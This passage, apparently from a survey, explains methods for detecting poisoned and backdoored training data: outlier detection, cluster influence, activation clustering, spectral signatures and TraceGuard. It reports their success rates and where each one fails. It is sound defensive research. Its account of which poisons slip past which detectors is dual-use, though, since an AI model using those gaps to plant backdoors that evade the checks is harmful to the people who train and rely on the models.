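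Outlier detection can miss every poison when the poisons follow the distribution of the clean data. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* with their system, GOPHER, which searches for groups of training data that make a model biased. They planted poisons with an attack that harms a model's accuracy and fairness. LocalOutlierFactor, a standard outlier detector that compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours, found none of them.

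The same kind of detector had worked well on the optimised spam poisons, with the help of trusted data, so its performance depends heavily on the attack. Pradhan and colleagues then clustered the training data and ranked the clusters by an influence estimate that includes second-order terms. The top two clusters contained almost 70% of the poisons. Pradhan and colleagues don't report the clusters' sizes, so it isn't clear how many clean points an auditor would have to examine to find those poisons.

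### Groups in a network's representations

A network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. In a backdoored classifier of traffic signs, for instance, it recognises a real speed limit sign by the features of speed limit signs, but it recognises a poisoned stop sign by the features of a stop sign and the sticker on it. Activation clustering uses this difference. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, give these steps:

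1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example.
3. Separate the examples by label and reduce the activations to a few dimensions.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centres.
5. Decide whether either cluster contains poisons.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, more than 99% of poisons landed in a different cluster from the legitimate data. But k-means produces two clusters whether or not there has been an attack, so step 5 is essential. They offer three tests for this step. Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, so one much smaller cluster is suspicious. A high silhouette score, which means the clusters are well separated, is also suspicious, and they suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.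 The third test, exclusionary reclassification, is a group version of cross-fitting. The auditor retrains the model without the cluster, then counts how many of the cluster's examples the new model assigns to their own label and how many it assigns to the most common other class. If the second count is larger, the cluster is probably poisoned.

The first two tests need little computation once the network is trained, while the third needs a training run for each suspicious cluster. Clustering works less well when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10 images, where the features of poisoned and clean images don't separate well. In the Δ-Influence benchmark, activation clustering stopped three of six attacks.

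Spectral signatures look for a dominant direction instead of two clusters. A group of poisons with similar features stretches the data towards it, so the direction in which the class varies most may point at the poisons. The method comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*:

1. Train the network and record a layer's representation of every example.
2. For each label, subtract the average representation.
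3. Find the direction v in which the remaining vectors vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its component along v.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples in each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons expected.
6. Retrain from scratch.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images. As few as 250 poisoned images made the network misclassify more than 90% of test images with the trigger. The method removed many of the poisoned images, and often all. After retraining, the misclassification rate was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. Adding mislabelled cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value, which measures the variation along v, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

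This check also removes many clean images. An auditor who expects up to 250 poisons in an unknown class removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. Even if all 250 poisons are among them, precision is under 7%.

Tran and colleagues also prove when the method works. If the clean and poisoned groups each have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and poisons make up a share ε of the class, the method separates them when the distance between the two averages satisfies

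distance² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The condition requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the data is poisoned, and 173σ apart when one image in 5,001 is. It is sufficient but not necessary, and the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the required distance grows quickly as poisons become rarer. Attacks can still work at low rates. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), backdoors in models of program code succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned, where the formula requires a distance of about 24σ. The method can also fail at higher rates if the poisons' features resemble clean ones, as *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) found for most of the class pairs it tested.

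Neither method is well suited to finding a single mislabelled copy. Suppose a class has 5,000 images, normally distributed along the direction in which they vary most, with standard deviation σ. Splitting the class in half along that direction reduces the total squared distance to the cluster centres by about 3,200σ². Giving one image its own cluster would reduce the total by more only if that image were over 56σ from the average, so k-means would normally leave the copy among thousands of clean images. Many copies could form a visible cluster or direction, but merging duplicates would find them with less work.

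### Combining several rankings

Each of these traces is absent from some attacks, which is a reason to combine them. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, do this for collections of images paired with text. Their method uses public image and text encoders, so it needs no access to the model under attack and no training. It computes six features:

- Two measures of neighbour support show whether examples with similar images also have similar text, and whether examples with similar text also have similar images.
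- Neighbour disagreement compares the examples reached by going to image neighbours and then to their text neighbours with those reached in the opposite order.
- The support gap is the drop in similarity between an example's neighbours in one medium and the same neighbours in the other.
- Text frequency is the share of the collection that contains the example's most common phrase.
- Erasure gain is how much better the text matches the texts of similar images after one phrase is removed.

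If the text were just a class label, the first measure would be the share of an image's neighbours that have the same label, which is what the neighbour check measures.

TraceGuard turns the six features into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in their top 10%. It starts from a ranking whose top examples also score highly in the others. For each possible cut-off, it computes c, the average count above the cut-off minus the average below it. It then chooses the share p of the data that makes p(c − 2) largest, provided c is at least 1.

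Suppose the top 5% of examples have an average count of 4. The average over the whole collection must be 0.5, so the rest average about 0.32 and p(c − 2) is 0.084. If the next 15% have an average count of 1, p(c − 2) is negative at a cut-off of 20%, so the method stops at 5%. Finally, the method looks for phrases that the suspects share, or for a sharp drop in one of the feature values, and may replace the suspects with a better-defined group.

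Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean data. VDC, which had the highest recall of the other filters, removed 46.9% of the poisons and 23.0% of the clean data. After training on the data filtered by TraceGuard, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations. How TraceGuard combines the rankings mattered a great deal. In a test on five attacks, simply averaging the six features' ranks and removing the same number of examples left success rates between 24% and 100%, compared with at most 3.2% for the full method.

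High recall didn't always stop the attack. Against the ToxicTextCLIP attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons, but the attack's success rate stayed around 94%. In a separate test, deleting only the poisons TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79%, while deleting all the poisons lowered it to 1.6%.

The method also removed between 5% and 20% of collections that contained no poisons. If no cut-off meets its conditions, it uses the smallest one on its list, so it can't report that the data looks clean. Against one attack, BadCLIP++, it missed the poisons at all four tested rates below 5%. It is designed for poisons that work as a group and leave a repeated pattern, and a single high-leverage copy doesn't need to do either.

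More generally, attacks optimised against known filters have beaten them, as Li, Xiao and colleagues note of earlier defences.

### Matching checks to poisons

The table lists the checks to try first for each kind of poison. "Reasoning" means the match follows from how the poison and the check work, but no published detection rate supports it.

| Poison | Checks to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
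| One mislabelled copy, target known | Distance of every training input from the target | Reasoning |
| One mislabelled copy, target unknown | Neighbours' labels and cross-fitted loss | Reasoning, with indirect support from the feature collisions in Peri and colleagues |
| Several copies of the target | Search for duplicates, then the checks for one copy | Reasoning |
| Many flipped labels | Neighbours' labels | Measured: error stayed near the clean level in Paudice and colleagues' relabelling tests |
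| Optimised points with extreme features | Distance from trusted data | Measured: error fell from 39.1% to 7.0% on digits in Paudice and colleagues' outlier tests |
| Correctly labelled images placed near the target in feature space | Neighbours' labels, using features from a clean network | Measured: Peri and colleagues removed 799 of 800 and 510 of 510 poisons |
| Poisons that follow the clean distribution | Influence of whole clusters | Measured once: almost 70% of poisons in two clusters, and none found by outlier detection, in Pradhan and colleagues |
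| Backdoor with many similar poisons | Activation clustering or spectral signatures | Measured by Chen and colleagues and Tran and colleagues, with failures when the features overlap |
| Image and text pairs with a repeated pattern | TraceGuard | Measured: 98.4% average recall in Li, Xiao and colleagues, with failures at low poisoning rates |
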